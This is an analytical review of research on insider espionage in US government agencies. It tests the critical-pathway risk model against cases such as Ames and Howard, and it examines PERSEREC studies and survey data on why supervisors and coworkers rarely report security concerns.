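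Many of the best-known signs came too late to explain why Ames began spying. One supervisor recalled that he was drunk about three times a week in Rome between 1986 and 1988. He later paid cash for a $540,000 house on a salary of less than $70,000. In the summer of either 1984 or 1985, he got so drunk at a CIA–FBI softball game that someone had to drive him home, and he left his badge and papers on the field. If the game was in 1985, he was already a spy.

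### A looser sequence

Ames's record fits the proposed order only roughly. If the important stressor was his setback in Ankara, stress came before most of his bad behavior and before the CIA's weak responses to it. If it was his divorce, stress came after many years of both.

The model's developers have since loosened the sequence. By 2022 they were emphasizing that stress and poor organizational responses can affect a person at any stage. An employer's first mistake can be hiring someone with obvious problems. The developers used Ames to show how hard it is to weigh troubles from different periods of a life. They could not say how long the effect of an alcoholic father or a failed year at college lasts. To score a case, they mostly add the factors together, giving recent stressors extra weight. They acknowledged that risk might instead jump at some threshold, or that some factors might multiply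 the effect of others.

Shaw (2024) describes further additions to the model, many suggested by security staff trained in it. Stressors now include organizational upheavals, such as mergers and changes of leadership, and events that affect whole communities, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. They also include conflict between an employee's values and the employer's. Immaturity, in the form of naivety or gullibility, is now listed as a predisposition. Shaw also warns managers not to assume that an employee in therapy is no longer a risk, and suggests that a period of suicidal thinking may sometimes open the way to an insider act. He presents these ideas as hypotheses.

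These changes probably make the model more realistic. A foreign service may deceive a young guard who has no grievance or debt, and the older list barely covered such cases. But each new category also makes it easier to find something in anyone's life that fits.

### What would count against the model

Part of the proposed order is true by definition. Predispositions date from before the job, most concerning behavior happens during it, and an organization can respond to misconduct only after it happens. It is still unclear whether stress usually comes before the misconduct. Researchers could test this by dating each event in a large set of cases and counting how often stress came first. They would have to do the same for employees who never betrayed anyone, because stress may come before misconduct among them too.

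Shaw and Sellers base their claim about the order of events on Rhiannon Weaver's unpublished manuscript, which is also the source of their figures on trouble at work. Outside readers therefore cannot check how she dated the events or how many cases followed the expected order. Later in the same article, they more accurately list the order as a hypothesis still to be tested.

The model's claim about organizational responses is even harder to refute. In 1983 the CIA abruptly fired Edward Lee Howard, a trainee bound for Moscow, after he made damaging admissions during a polygraph test. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, he grew more bitter and decided in late 1984 to betray CIA operations to the KGB. Within about a year, the same part of the agency produced two spies, one it had tolerated and one it had dismissed. The model classes both responses as problematic. In hindsight,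 almost any response can look like a mistake if the person later became a spy, so the claim could be refuted only if researchers judged the response without knowing how the case ended.

The other categories are nearly as broad. An employee whose father drank, who recently married, who files expense claims late and whose boss hasn't noticed would have an entry under all four headings. Shaw and Sellers say that very few employees show every factor, but they give no figures for employees or for spies. Severity matters, and Ames's record was far worse than this employee's. But Ames said the counselor who saw him in 1983 told him that his drinking was not serious compared with that of many others in his directorate.

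The statement about normal people has a similar weakness. Once someone has committed espionage, it is easy to find evidence that he was never well-adjusted, and people may treat the crime itself as evidence. A fair test would need assessments made before the espionage. The statement is also somewhat at odds with the developers' more recent view that some insiders will hide their troubles. They cite Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spied for Cuba, as an example, although Shaw and Sellers had used her to illustrate concerning behavior.

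There is little evidence for the claim that people can leave the path. The model is based mainly on people who were caught, so its cases include almost nobody who came close to betrayal and turned back. Its developers suggest that counseling, religious or civic life, a close relationship or a sensible supervisor may lower the risk, but they leave testing this to future research.

The developers answer most of these objections by agreeing that the model is unfinished. They accept that it is largely descriptive, that it draws on offenders who were caught, and that nobody has fully validated it. They defend its flexibility by arguing that insiders differ greatly and can reach the same act by different routes. That view is reasonable, but no single case can disprove a model that allows many routes in almost any order. The only way to test it is to check whether people who betray their organizations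 score higher than people who don't.

The developers have reported one small step in this direction. In a pilot study, employees with no known problems averaged a score of 14.8, people referred for investigation averaged 27.0, and known offenders averaged 51.7. The scores rise as the model predicts, but the developers called the results preliminary and did not give the group sizes or say whether the scorers knew which group each person belonged to. Part of the difference may also arise because the score adds up reported problems, and investigators collect far more information about an offender than an employer normally holds on anyone else.

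Shaw also reports that different raters score the same case similarly, and that a 20-minute version of the scoring tool gives results close to those of the two-hour version. These findings concern consistency in scoring, not whether people with high scores go on to betray their employers. Shaw is the founder and chief executive of Insider Risk Group, which sells training in the model, so independent tests would be stronger evidence.

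The developers have proposed a better comparison among employees with no history of insider acts, people whom investigators suspected and then cleared, and proven offenders. The cleared suspects are especially useful because investigators will have examined their lives too. If they scored nearly as high as the offenders, the model would mainly be measuring how closely someone had been investigated.

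## How often did coworkers notice something and not report it?

The Stilwell Commission, which reviewed Defense Department security after John Walker's arrest, concluded in 1985 that commanders or supervisors had known of relevant conduct in "virtually every recent espionage case". The commission added that recognizing and reporting this conduct might have affected the spy's continued access to secrets. Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003) quote this statement in *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, a PERSEREC study of why people with clearances so rarely report one another.

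The statement covers commanders and supervisors, not coworkers, and gives no number of cases. It also combines how often somebody saw a sign, how often that person recognized it as a security matter, and how often they told anyone who could act on it.

Suppose coworkers saw something odd in 80 of 100 espionage cases, thought it might be a security matter in 20, and reported it in 10. The reporting rate could be given as 10 percent of all cases, about 13 percent of those where coworkers noticed something odd, or 50 percent of those where they thought it might be a security matter. Better training might help in the 60 cases where coworkers noticed something but did not see it as a possible security matter. It would do much less in the 10 where they suspected a security matter but did not report it.

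No published study appears to have measured how often coworkers noticed something and did not report it across a set of espionage cases. Wood and Marshall-Mies interviewed 45 security and management officials at 20 federal agencies and found that none of the agencies kept figures on how often people used their reporting channels or whether the channels worked. They concluded that no data existed on how much supervisors and coworkers reported, to whom, or with what result.

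### Whitworth and Pollard

Jerry Whitworth belonged to Walker's spy ring while serving in the Navy. His colleagues saw him monitor and copy a sensitive communications line without authorization. They also saw classified papers in his personal locker and knew he took classified material home. They assumed he was trying to keep his work up to date, and none of them reported him before his arrest. Wood and Marshall-Mies take this account from a 1987 book by John Barron.

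Whitworth's colleagues noticed a great deal but didn't recognize what it meant. They could have reported him without suspecting espionage, since taking classified papers home breaks the rules whatever the reason. But their duty to report was less explicit than it later became. The Defense Department's main personnel security regulation had required supervisors to report since at least 1979, but didn't extend the requirement to coworkers until 1987, after Whitworth's arrest.

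Wood and Marshall-Mies say the colleagues' silence allowed the ring to continue. They may be right, although a security officer who received a report might have accepted the same innocent explanation.

Jonathan Pollard, the Navy analyst who spied for Israel, is cited as an example of a report that worked. His supervisor had caught him lying about his dealings with another agency and noticed that his work was late. Pollard was also requesting so many Top Secret documents that logging them burdened the clerk. The supervisor decided to get rid of him as a bad employee but did not suspect a security problem.

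A coworker reported seeing Pollard leave the building late on a Friday afternoon with a package of Top Secret material and get into a car with his wife. Investigators confirmed that he was regularly removing large quantities of classified documents.

Pollard's supervisor had seen several signs over a longer period, but he recognized what they meant only after the coworker's single report. If he had managed to dismiss Pollard first, the espionage might have ended without anyone discovering it.

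The strongest warning signs in both cases came from the spying itself, so reporting them could not have prevented the first act of espionage. In a later case, Jack Teixeira's Air National Guard colleagues saw some of his misconduct before he was arrested for leaking documents online. Cases like these can't show how often coworkers notice such signs.

### "In most cases"

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) makes a much broader claim in *Exploitation of Insider Access*, a brochure for companies doing classified work. The agency says that an insider's colleagues admit "in most cases" that they saw something suspicious and did not report it.

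The brochure gives no source for this and does not say how many cases the agency looked at or when they happened. At least one other military handout repeats the sentence almost word for word. The Stilwell Commission's statement is an unlikely origin, because it concerns supervisors and does not mention any admissions. Project Slammer's interviewers did speak with some coworkers of convicted spies, so the claim could come from an unpublished finding of that project, but this is a guess. Without a source, the sentence is better treated as a training message than as a research finding.

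Even if the agency has good records, the claim could still mislead. Investigators usually question coworkers after an arrest, when ordinary behavior may look suspicious in hindsight. Espionage cases are also a biased sample, because if a coworker reports a troubled colleague early and the employer moves that person to other work, there may never be a case to count.

The agency also combines two failures when it says that coworkers did not recognize the pattern, or did not want to get involved or cause trouble for a colleague. The first group did not know they had anything to report, while the second had some idea and chose to stay silent.

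### Two figures of 80 percent

Shaw and Sellers give a more precise figure, saying that 80 percent of offenders had already come to their organization's attention, but their citation for it is muddled. In the text, they attribute it to a 2010 study of insiders' actions on computer systems, which they say they have already cited. The 2010 study of insiders that they cite earlier is Rhiannon Weaver's manuscript, which they use for figures on people who dealt with foreign governments. But their endnote for the 80 percent figure leads to Fischer's article.

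The figure almost certainly comes from *Computer System Sabotage in Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2005), a joint report by the US Secret Service and CERT, the computer security program at Carnegie Mellon University. Shaw and Sellers cite it elsewhere in their article. The report contains the same percentage and nearly the same examples of bad behavior: tardiness, truancy, arguments with coworkers and poor job performance.

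The researchers studied 49 incidents between 1996 and 2002 in which insiders used computers to harm an organization or a particular person. More than four-fifths of the organizations were private companies. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84 percent of the incidents, and 59 percent of the insiders no longer worked for the organization when they attacked it.

These cases also give little evidence that coworkers usually kept quiet. Among the insiders whose earlier behavior had worried someone, people at work had noticed it in 97 percent of cases, and it had consequences in 74 percent. This works out to consequences for about 59 percent of all the insiders. Many employers evidently knew about the problem and had already responded to it.

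A Defense Department training course gives another 80 percent figure, this one about spies. The course, from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA, 2024), cites "one report" in which known US spies showed behaviors of security concern 80 percent of the time, experienced a life crisis 25 percent of the time, and volunteered 70 percent of the time.

The course does not name the report. The 25 percent figure matches Herbig and Wiskoff's finding that about a quarter of spies had had a personal crisis, so the figures may come from PERSEREC's database. But Herbig and Wiskoff counted 94 volunteers and 54 recruits, which would make the share of volunteers 64 percent, so not all the figures match.

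The two figures measure different things, so they do not confirm each other. In the sabotage report, 80 percent is the share of insiders whose behavior somebody had noticed, while in the training course it is the share of spies who showed such behavior, whether or not anyone saw it. For instance, a spy's gambling debts might appear in court records even if no coworker knew about them.

### Who knew about attacks on employers' computers?

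Shaw and Sellers also misattribute their figures on planning, which was noticeable in 37 percent of attacks and known to someone else in 31 percent. They cite Secret Service and CERT's *Insider Threat Study* of 2004, an earlier report on banks and other financial companies, but both percentages and the breakdown of who knew come from the sabotage report. The banking report also contains a figure of 31 percent, but for incidents in which the planning was noticeable, which may explain the mistake.

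| | Sabotage report | Banking report |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 49 incidents | 23 incidents, 26 insiders |
| Most common motive | Revenge, 84% | Financial gain, 81% |
| Earlier behavior had worried someone | 80% | 27% |
| Planning was noticeable | 37% | 31% |
| Someone else knew of the plans or activities | 31% | 85% |
| A coworker knew of them | About 20% | 22% |

Coworkers knew in 22 percent of the incidents in the banking report, so the 85 percent figure is a poor guide to how often colleagues ignored crimes. In 74 percent of incidents, those who knew included people who had taken part or stood to benefit, and who therefore had obvious reasons not to report it. Friends knew in 13 percent and family members in 9 percent.

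The sabotage report counts coworkers as a share of the cases where someone other than the saboteur knew something about the plans or activities. Coworkers knew in 64 percent of those cases, or about 20 percent of all cases, so the overall share is roughly one in five in both reports. The two sets of cases probably overlap slightly, since both include a few acts of sabotage against financial firms.

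The reports differ much more on earlier behavior, partly because their percentages have different denominators. The 80 percent is a share of the cases for which researchers had information, while the 27 percent is a share of all 26 insiders, including eight for whom they had none. Among the other 18, seven (39 percent) had worried a supervisor or coworker, which is still only about half the rate among saboteurs.

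Motive may explain the rest. An employee who wants revenge has often already quarreled with someone, but one who is stealing money has good reason to be pleasant. The banking researchers describe a respected salesman who committed credit card fraud after 10 years of outstanding service.

Money is the most common motive in PERSEREC's files, so some spies may resemble the bank insiders more than the saboteurs. Others are angry and may be more like the saboteurs. Neither the 80 percent figure nor the 39 percent figure can be applied to spies as a group.

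### What clearance files contain

Government files provide better figures on reporting, although they cover people with clearances in general, very few of whom are spies. Wood and Marshall-Mies summarize a study by Fischer and Morgan of 864 cases from fiscal 1998 in which the Defense Department revoked a clearance. Fischer and Morgan looked at the source of the "issue information," meaning anything that raised doubts about the person.

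| Source of issue information | Enlisted | Officers | Civilians | Contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person concerned | 16% | 16% | 17% | 19% |
| Supervisor | 13% | 13% | 4% | 5% |
| Police reports | 8% | 8% | 8% | 10% |
| Creditors | 6% | 6% | 7% | 4% |

Coworkers supplied about 1 percent in two of the four groups and less in the other two. They contributed less than creditors did. Wood and Marshall-Mies link the higher figures for military supervisors to a tradition of commanders knowing more about their subordinates' lives.

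The percentages are shares of the information in the files. They don't measure how many coworkers noticed something, so they can't show that only one coworker in 100 reported what they saw. If a coworker told the supervisor and the supervisor then told the security office, the file might well list only the supervisor.

Kramer and colleagues studied what people tell investigators who ask them directly. Cleared employees are reinvestigated periodically, and investigators may interview people who know them. The researchers reviewed a random sample of 4,721 reinvestigation files from four agencies. Supervisors provided relevant information in 2 to 5 percent of the cases where investigators interviewed them, and coworkers in 1 to 3 percent. Former spouses did so in 16 to 29 percent, but investigators interviewed them in very few cases.

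Wood and Marshall-Mies reason that if coworkers say so little when questioned, they are unlikely to come forward on their own. This is sensible, but the low figures do not prove that coworkers were hiding anything. Most of the reinvestigations found no problem, so many coworkers may have had nothing to report. The researchers also acknowledge that investigators may not have been asking the right questions.

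Supervisors and coworkers can report a problem to security at any time without being asked, but if they wait until an investigator interviews them for a reinvestigation, security may not hear about it until years after they first noticed it.

The evidence on self-initiated reports consists mainly of security managers' opinions. In a 1991 study by Bosshardt, DuBois and Crawford, security managers rated different groups' willingness to report from 1 (very unwilling) to 10 (very willing). Supervisors averaged 5.8 and coworkers 3.2. The managers gave higher ratings to the usefulness of these groups' information, at 7.1 for supervisors and 5.7 for coworkers, and named both groups among the sources with the most unused potential.

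The officials Wood and Marshall-Mies interviewed a decade later gave a similar ranking. Self-reports were the most common, often made just before a reinvestigation, followed by reports from supervisors. Coworkers very rarely reported anyone, and when they did, it was mostly for conduct that might affect them directly, such as violence or safety breaches.

These security officials know how few reports they receive, but they can't count what employees saw and didn't report, because a coworker who noticed a great deal and stayed silent leaves no more record with them than one who noticed nothing.

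### A survey of people who saw something

A better approach is to ask employees what they saw and whether they reported it. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects federal civil servants from abuses in personnel decisions, did this in an anonymous 1992 survey on fraud, waste and abuse. Of those surveyed, 18 percent had seen or obtained direct evidence of serious misconduct in the previous 12 months, and half of them had reported it. When the board asked in 1983, 23 percent had observed something, and only 30 percent of them had reported it.

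Wood and Marshall-Mies pick out the four kinds of misconduct that seem closest to security offenses. The survey had 13,432 respondents.

| Misconduct | People who observed it | Share who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a government post for private gain | 281 | 35% |
| Stealing government property | 140 | 37% |
| Stealing government money | 47 | 53% |
| Taking bribes or kickbacks | 23 | 78% |

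The reporting rate more than doubles between the first row and the last. Wood and Marshall-Mies take this as evidence that people are more likely to report an offense they consider extremely serious. The pattern fits that explanation, but the last row covers only 23 people, about 18 of whom reported the bribe. Employees may also be surer that they have witnessed a crime when money changes hands than when a manager uses an official car.

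Reporting rates for signs of espionage could be higher than these because spying is more serious than petty theft, or lower because coworkers seldom see it plainly. Robert Giacalone, who reviewed research on whistleblowing for PERSEREC, expected people to report security-related behavior even less often than other misconduct, because they do not see how something like a drinking problem relates to national security.

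People are much more optimistic when they predict their own behavior. In a survey of public attitudes that Wood published in 2001, four-fifths of respondents said they would report a coworker for violating security rules. Half would do so immediately, and the others only if the coworker continued after being asked to stop. Wood and Marshall-Mies note that there is no evidence these people would do what they said.

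The two researchers recommended that PERSEREC regularly survey Defense Department employees in the same way as the Merit Systems Protection Board, asking what they had seen, whether they had reported it and what happened next. Such a survey could have measured how often people noticed something and how often those same people reported it. The researchers also wanted the department's clearance database to record who made each report.

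### The 2019 underreporting study

In 2019 PERSEREC still described the extent of underreporting as unknown and tried to measure it from existing records. *Personnel Security Underreporting* (Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019) started with serious events that other Defense Department systems had recorded between 2014 and 2017. These included allegations of sexual assault, Army criminal investigations, positive drug tests, arrests, and discharges for alcoholism, drugs or criminal misconduct.

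Under the department's rules, each of these events should also have led to an incident report in the Joint Personnel Adjudication System (JPAS), which held the department's clearance records. The local security manager enters the report for adjudicators, the officials who decide on clearances, to review. The researchers looked up each person in JPAS by Social Security number and checked for a report about the event.

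A person's incident report might be about something unrelated, so the researchers counted a report only if the security manager had filed it under a relevant guideline, such as drug involvement or criminal conduct. In most cases, the report also had to come within one, two or six months after the event. For discharges, the researchers searched the months beforehand, since the misconduct comes before the discharge. The Army investigation records gave only a year, so for these they accepted any relevant report from the same year or the next.

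The strictest test in the table below counts reports under only one guideline and, where exact dates exist, within one month. The broadest test counts reports under any relevant guideline and within the longest period.

| Event | Number | Reported, strictest test | Reported, broadest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged sexual assault | 9,523 | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| Army criminal investigation | 78,484 | 26.7% | 33.8% |
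| Positive drug test | 64,918 | 1.6% | 9.3% |
| Arrest | 687 | 7.1% | 14.3% |
| Arrest warrant | 118 | 4.2% | 5.9% |
| Protection order | 182 | 4.9% | 10.4% |
| Discharge for alcoholism | 2,957 | 1.2% | 19.1% |
| Discharge for drugs | 20,875 | 1.4% | 35.0% |
| Discharge for criminal misconduct | 27,368 | 1.2% | 19.7% |

Dickerhoof and colleagues summarize these results as underreporting of between 65 and 99 percent. They give 14.3 percent as the broadest figure for arrests and repeat it, apparently by mistake, for warrants and protection orders. The table instead uses percentages calculated from their counts, seven of 118 warrants and 19 of 182 protection orders. At least 94 percent of the warrants and about 90 percent of the protection orders therefore had no matching report, while they state a minimum of 86 percent for both.

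The highest underreporting figures are the least reliable. A discharge takes time to process, so a commander may have reported the misconduct well before the person's last month of service, and the strictest test would miss that report. The researchers think the true figures for discharges are probably near the lower end of their range. The broadest test can understate underreporting, because it may match an event to a report about other misconduct in the same few months. Even so, it found reports for no more than 35 percent of the events of any one kind.

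The findings apply mainly to the armed forces. Of the 200,215 people in the study, 189,553 had a military affiliation and 7,381 were contractors. The records did not cover the department's intelligence agencies. The researchers could not tell whether commanders had dealt with the unreported events locally, or whether any of the events had harmed national security.

The study also does not measure how often coworkers stayed silent. Every event in it was already in an official record, so somebody had noticed it and treated it as misconduct or a serious allegation. Laboratories, for example, send positive drug test results to the person's command within six days, and commanders are responsible for reporting illegal drug use. Dickerhoof and colleagues call commanders "a critical point of failure" for this reason. Even if a coworker reported a colleague's drug use to the commander, the adjudicators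 might never have heard about it.

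## Why did people stay silent, and what happened when they spoke up?

Most of the evidence on why people with clearances stay silent comes from the interviews and focus groups that Wood and Marshall-Mies ran for their 2003 PERSEREC study. They first reviewed the government's reporting rules and earlier research. The scholars Robert Giacalone and Theodore Sarbin reviewed the wider literature on informing and whistleblowing. The researchers then interviewed security directors and other managers, 25 at 10 Defense Department agencies and 20 at 10 agencies outside the department.

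They also held six focus groups, two at an intelligence agency and two at each of two military installations. At each site, one group was for supervisors and the other for employees who supervised nobody. 20 supervisors and 19 coworkers took part, most of them cleared for Top Secret or a more restricted category of intelligence. The researchers promised them anonymity and asked five broad questions, including whether the government should even try to get people to report one another.

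Thirty-nine people at three sites can't represent the whole cleared workforce. The security contact at each site also chose whom to invite, so employees who distrusted the security office may have been less likely to attend. The groups are still useful because participants explained their reasons at length, and clearance files don't record those reasons.

### What people said they would report

Supervisors said they would report foreign contacts, security violations, unexplained affluence, misuse of computers and violence at work. If a matter was really important, one said, "there is no one in this room who wouldn't report to Security." They were much less willing to report drinking, marital trouble, mental illness or sexual behavior. One supervisor guessed that for every drinking or emotional problem reported, 100 go unreported.

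Coworkers made a similar distinction. One ranked visible security violations first, then problems that a hostile outsider could exploit, such as alcohol, drugs and gambling, and private matters last. That person would report a private matter only if they had worked with the colleague, knew that the matter was relevant to security, and could prove it. Few coworkers could meet this standard. NCIS, the Navy's criminal investigative service, asks for much less. In a leaflet, it tells staff not to investigate a suspicion themselves before reporting it.

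Coworkers thought drinking problems were serious but personal. Another participant described a man who reeked of alcohol in the elevator. Everyone knew about his drinking, which continued even after managers disciplined him. Someone else had smelled alcohol on a colleague at lunchtime but had never seen him do anything wrong at work.

The focus group participants' confidence about serious breaches may be misplaced. They imagine a breach that they recognize at once, but at work they may see only a colleague putting a folder in a bag. Jerry Whitworth's colleagues knew he was taking classified papers home, a plain breach, and they found an innocent explanation for it. The Center for Development of Security Excellence's *Insider Threat Awareness*, a guide for a government training course, opens with three more recent insiders, Benjamin Bishop, Gregory Justice and John Neumann. According to the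 center, their coworkers saw them act suspiciously and some suspected something was wrong, but almost none said much about it.

### Reasons for silence

Participants said they could not see how a drinking problem or a divorce threatened national security. Giacalone thought this would keep reporting low, because alcoholism's harm to the country is less obvious than its harm to the drinker. He recommended training that explains the connection.

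Sarbin argued that, apart from rare cases such as Jonathan Pollard's, conduct at work reveals little about who is ready to spy. In his view, the reporting rules assume that unreliable conduct reveals a character flaw, and that such a flaw predisposes someone to espionage. He cited research going back to the 1920s that contradicts this, because the same person may behave badly in one situation and honorably in another.

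If Sarbin is right, training can make the connection convincing only by exaggerating it. Supporters of the critical-pathway model could reply that they look for an accumulation of troubles and don't expect much from any single one. But a coworker usually sees only one or two of those troubles and is asked to report a colleague on that basis.

Participants also feared harming a colleague. An employee who loses a clearance may also lose their job, and one supervisor joked that with the security office "it's the death penalty!" Supervisors preferred to counsel the person themselves or go to the personnel office, which had a range of milder penalties. They believed they knew their staff better than security officers did, and they disliked losing control of a case once they reported it.

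Supervisors may also have stayed silent for reasons other than concern for the employee. In the 1991 survey by Bosshardt and colleagues, security managers said that commanders worried about hurting a subordinate's career, but also about being short of people for a mission and looking like poor leaders. Supervisors in a focus group are unlikely to volunteer that last reason.

Under government policy, an employee who reported a friend could not know whether the friend would get counseling or lose the job. A 1986 executive order promised drug users in federal jobs "a helping hand", and a 1995 order favored keeping employees at work while they received help with emotional, medical or financial problems. Wood and Marshall-Mies observe that the government had added this supportive approach to an older system built around enforcement. Several agency officials they interviewed said senior managers,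 security officers, counselors and employees disagreed about whether someone who admitted a problem would be safe while getting treatment.

Employees also feared for themselves. Some said that colleagues somehow find out who made a report and turn against that person, especially in cramped offices. In the Merit Systems Protection Board's 1992 survey of federal employees, two-fifths of those who had reported fraud, waste or abuse said they had suffered or been threatened with retaliation. This gives the fear some support, but the figure combines threats with actual retaliation, and it concerns accusations of misconduct, which may provoke more anger than expressing concern about a colleague's drinking.

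Sarbin traced much of the silence to childhood, when people learn to be loyal to their friends and despise informers. He thought that loyalty might weaken as employees dealt with one another more through computers, but that ordinary politeness would still discourage reporting. He therefore considered it unreasonable to expect employees to volunteer reports. The participants were less pessimistic, and all the groups thought the duty to report was reasonable and should remain, but they wanted clearer rules.

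Some obstacles to reporting were more practical. A few coworkers saw their supervisor only once a year, and some did not know their workplace had a security manager.

### The 2005 list

Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended a short list of behaviors that plainly threaten national security, with examples of each. The list would exclude personal problems, and supervisors would instead refer people who had them to employee assistance programs, which offer counseling and other help.

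PERSEREC completed the list in 2005. The accompanying report was Wood, Crawford and Lang's *Reporting of Counterintelligence and Security Indicators by Supervisors and Coworkers*. According to PERSEREC's *Past Achievements*, members of several counterintelligence agencies edited the list, and the Defense Department included it in its instruction on counterintelligence reporting. PERSEREC also turned the list into a brochure.

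The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Personnel Security for Industry & Academia* page gives employers a guide of this kind. The center explains that people who have to make a judgment call often report nothing, so the guide covers only serious behaviors that require "little or no speculation". The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Reporting the Threat* lists similar behaviors, such as keeping classified material at home, or removing or copying it without authorization.

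A list like this would have helped Whitworth's colleagues, because taking papers home was reportable and they would not have needed to decide why he did it. It would have helped Pollard's supervisor less, since the supervisor's early doubts were about late work and a lie. The only behavior of Pollard's that clearly fits the list is leaving with Top Secret documents, which the coworker saw later.

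Such a list also leaves out most of what people could have noticed before the spying began. It would not include Aldrich Ames's drinking and divorce or Thomas Dolce's breakdown. The critical-pathway model depends on early signs like these because it is meant to let an employer step in before the crime. A list of security breaches will more often identify someone who has already started spying.

Wood and Marshall-Mies answered that people were not reporting personal problems anyway. That is a good argument about coworkers, who supplied almost none of the adverse information in the revocation cases that Fischer and Morgan studied. It is weaker for military supervisors, who supplied 13 percent of it. If those supervisors thought they only had to report what was on the short list, security offices could lose information they had been getting.

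Sending personal problems to counselors also splits up information about an employee. A counselor may know about the employee's drinking and a security officer about an unreported foreign contact, but nobody knows about both. This had already happened with Ames, whose supervisors apparently never saw the security office's memos about his drunken incidents.

Computer records can reveal some of what colleagues do not report. PERSEREC developed a system that searches more than 40 government and commercial databases for signs of trouble, and tested it in 2004 and 2005 on 12,710 people with Top Secret clearances. Such a search can find a debt or an arrest, but it is unlikely to find a failing marriage or heavy drinking that has not led to an arrest.

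PERSEREC's account of the list gives no figures on whether reporting increased after 2005. Coworkers also still need some judgment to use the list. For example, *Reporting the Threat* includes volunteering for extra duties in an attempt to gain more access, which a coworker may find hard to tell from ambition.

Clear rules may not be enough to get incidents reported, even when the facts are certain. Dickerhoof and colleagues found that most of the positive drug tests and arrests in their 2019 study had no matching report in the clearance database. They recommended sending such records to the database automatically and interviewing people in the field to learn why the reports were missing. They also asked whether managing security should always be someone's main job, since the department often assigns it as an extra duty.

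### Guides for supervisors

PERSEREC's later study, *Enhancing Supervisor Reporting of Behaviors of Concern* (2019), combined a literature review with expert interviews. It concluded that people are more likely to report if the system is clear, easy to use and trusted, and if they feel responsible enough to overcome their reluctance. The experts wanted much the same things the focus groups had asked for 16 years earlier: clearer policy, training based on realistic scenarios, and better relations between supervisors and security managers.

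Some of the experts added that the department should hold people accountable for failing to report. This might work for a commander who ignores a failed drug test, but it is harder to apply to a coworker who noticed that a friend seemed unhappy. It could also flood security offices with trivial reports from people protecting themselves.

The researchers also examined British assessment tools that let supervisors raise concerns about an employee early. They judged the tools an excellent model for assessing people in high-risk jobs, but unsuitable for use across the entire cleared workforce.

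In 2020 PERSEREC built a web guide that took the opposite approach from the 2005 list. It covers 18 behaviors, including conflicts with coworkers and abrupt changes in appearance or conduct, and directs supervisors to offices that can help. Supervisors can use it to respond to early signs of personal problems without treating the employee as a suspected spy.

The only test of the guide among these studies was small. Van Note, Pomeranz and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating a Supervisor Guide to Concerning Conduct*, tracked 37 website visitors from late January to early June 2021. The average visitor spent just under four minutes on the site in total. The researchers received 33 survey responses but could not tell how many people these came from. Only seven responses were to the general survey, and all seven respondents said they would recommend the guide.

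Nobody in the original group agreed to an interview, so the researchers interviewed five managers found through professional contacts. Most found the guide very useful. The results suggest that it is hard to get supervisors to try the guide, but that those who do tend to like it. The test did not measure whether anyone handled a troubled employee differently or made a report they would not otherwise have made.

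### When a report led nowhere

Coworkers in the 2003 focus groups acknowledged that relying on employees as the government's "eyes and ears" had not worked with Ames or Robert Hanssen. Silence was only part of the problem in Ames's case, because a supervisor had told headquarters about his drinking, to little effect. A colleague reported Ana Montes in 1996, but she continued spying for Cuba.

Wood and Marshall-Mies heard a similar story from a supervisor in a case unrelated to espionage. During a colleague's reinvestigation, the supervisor had said that the colleague should not hold a clearance, which she found hard to do. Officials dismissed the concern, and not long afterwards the colleague had a complete nervous breakdown. The supervisor said she would think two or three times before speaking up again.

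The officials may have had reasons that the supervisor never learned, and a breakdown does not show that someone would have mishandled secrets. But their response made her less likely to report again. In the 1992 survey of federal employees, some said they kept quiet because they believed nothing would be done. Some coworkers in the focus groups thought that senior staff in particular escaped discipline, and one said that people who see this wonder why they should bother.

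Wood and Marshall-Mies looked more closely at 49 reinvestigations in which supervisors or coworkers had given investigators security information. Supervisors sometimes supplied facts that no other source had provided, while coworkers rarely did. The information did not lead to the loss of a clearance in any of the 49 cases. This suggests that a report is less often a "death penalty" than supervisors feared. But the researchers picked the cases as illustrations and did not claim that they were typical, so the sample can't show how often a report leads to the loss of a clearance.

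Several agencies told the researchers that their security managers either overreacted to reports or ignored them. People who made a report often could not tell which had happened, because nobody told them the result. Coworkers said even a letter or email confirming that the security office had received the information would help.

The two researchers recommended that security managers acknowledge every report and, where appropriate, tell whoever made it how the case ended. They also wanted the department to guarantee confidentiality on request, so that only the security manager would know who had reported. NCIS goes further and accepts anonymous tips. Anonymity protects people more, but it can make it harder for investigators to ask them follow-up questions or tell them what happened. It also helps less in a small office, where the details of a report may reveal who made it.

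### Jeffrey Carney

Jeffrey Carney, who spied for East Germany while serving in the US Air Force, said from prison that he wished someone had spoken up about him. If somebody had told a supervisor that he had a problem and wasn't handling it well, he said, that "would have been enough to stop the process, at least for a while."

Wood and Marshall-Mies write that such help might have prevented his espionage. Carney himself spoke only of stopping the process for a time. He was also looking back from prison, where a spy has good reason to emphasize what other people failed to do. Nobody can know what he would have done if a colleague had spoken up.

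His statement is still useful because he wanted someone to notice that he was struggling and a supervisor to act on it. He didn't say that a colleague should have suspected him of espionage. The 2005 list would not have prompted anyone to notice or act, but the 2020 guide might have. The outcome would also have depended on how the supervisor responded.

### When intervention backfires

A harsh response may push a troubled employee toward the act it is meant to prevent. Edward Lee Howard grew more bitter after the CIA dismissed him, and later betrayed its operations. Band and colleagues counted punishment by an employer among the stressful events that made sabotage and espionage more likely. Similarly, when the earlier behavior of saboteurs studied by the Secret Service and CERT had worried someone, they had usually faced consequences for it before they attacked.

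These cases show that discipline can fail, but not that it raises the risk on average, because they leave out employees whose problems ended with a warning or dismissal. A fair comparison would need employees with similar problems whose employers responded differently.

It is also unclear what the CIA should have done with Howard. Sending him to Moscow after his polygraph admissions could have been worse than dismissing him. Dismissal kept him from learning new secrets, but he still knew the ones he had already learned, so how the agency treated him afterward mattered.

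Officials at some agencies told Wood and Marshall-Mies that zero-tolerance policies discouraged employees from reporting themselves as well as others. Losing self-reports would be serious because the government learns most from the employees themselves. In a 1995 study of background investigations at four agencies, PERSEREC found that in 81 percent of the cases with adverse information, the person under investigation had provided it.

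Officials at about a third of the agencies recommended more emphasis on early help. Some proposed a "safe harbor" for employees who admit a problem, and a way to track whether it worked. But an offer of help can also become an excuse for doing nothing more, as when the CIA gave Ames a single counseling session.

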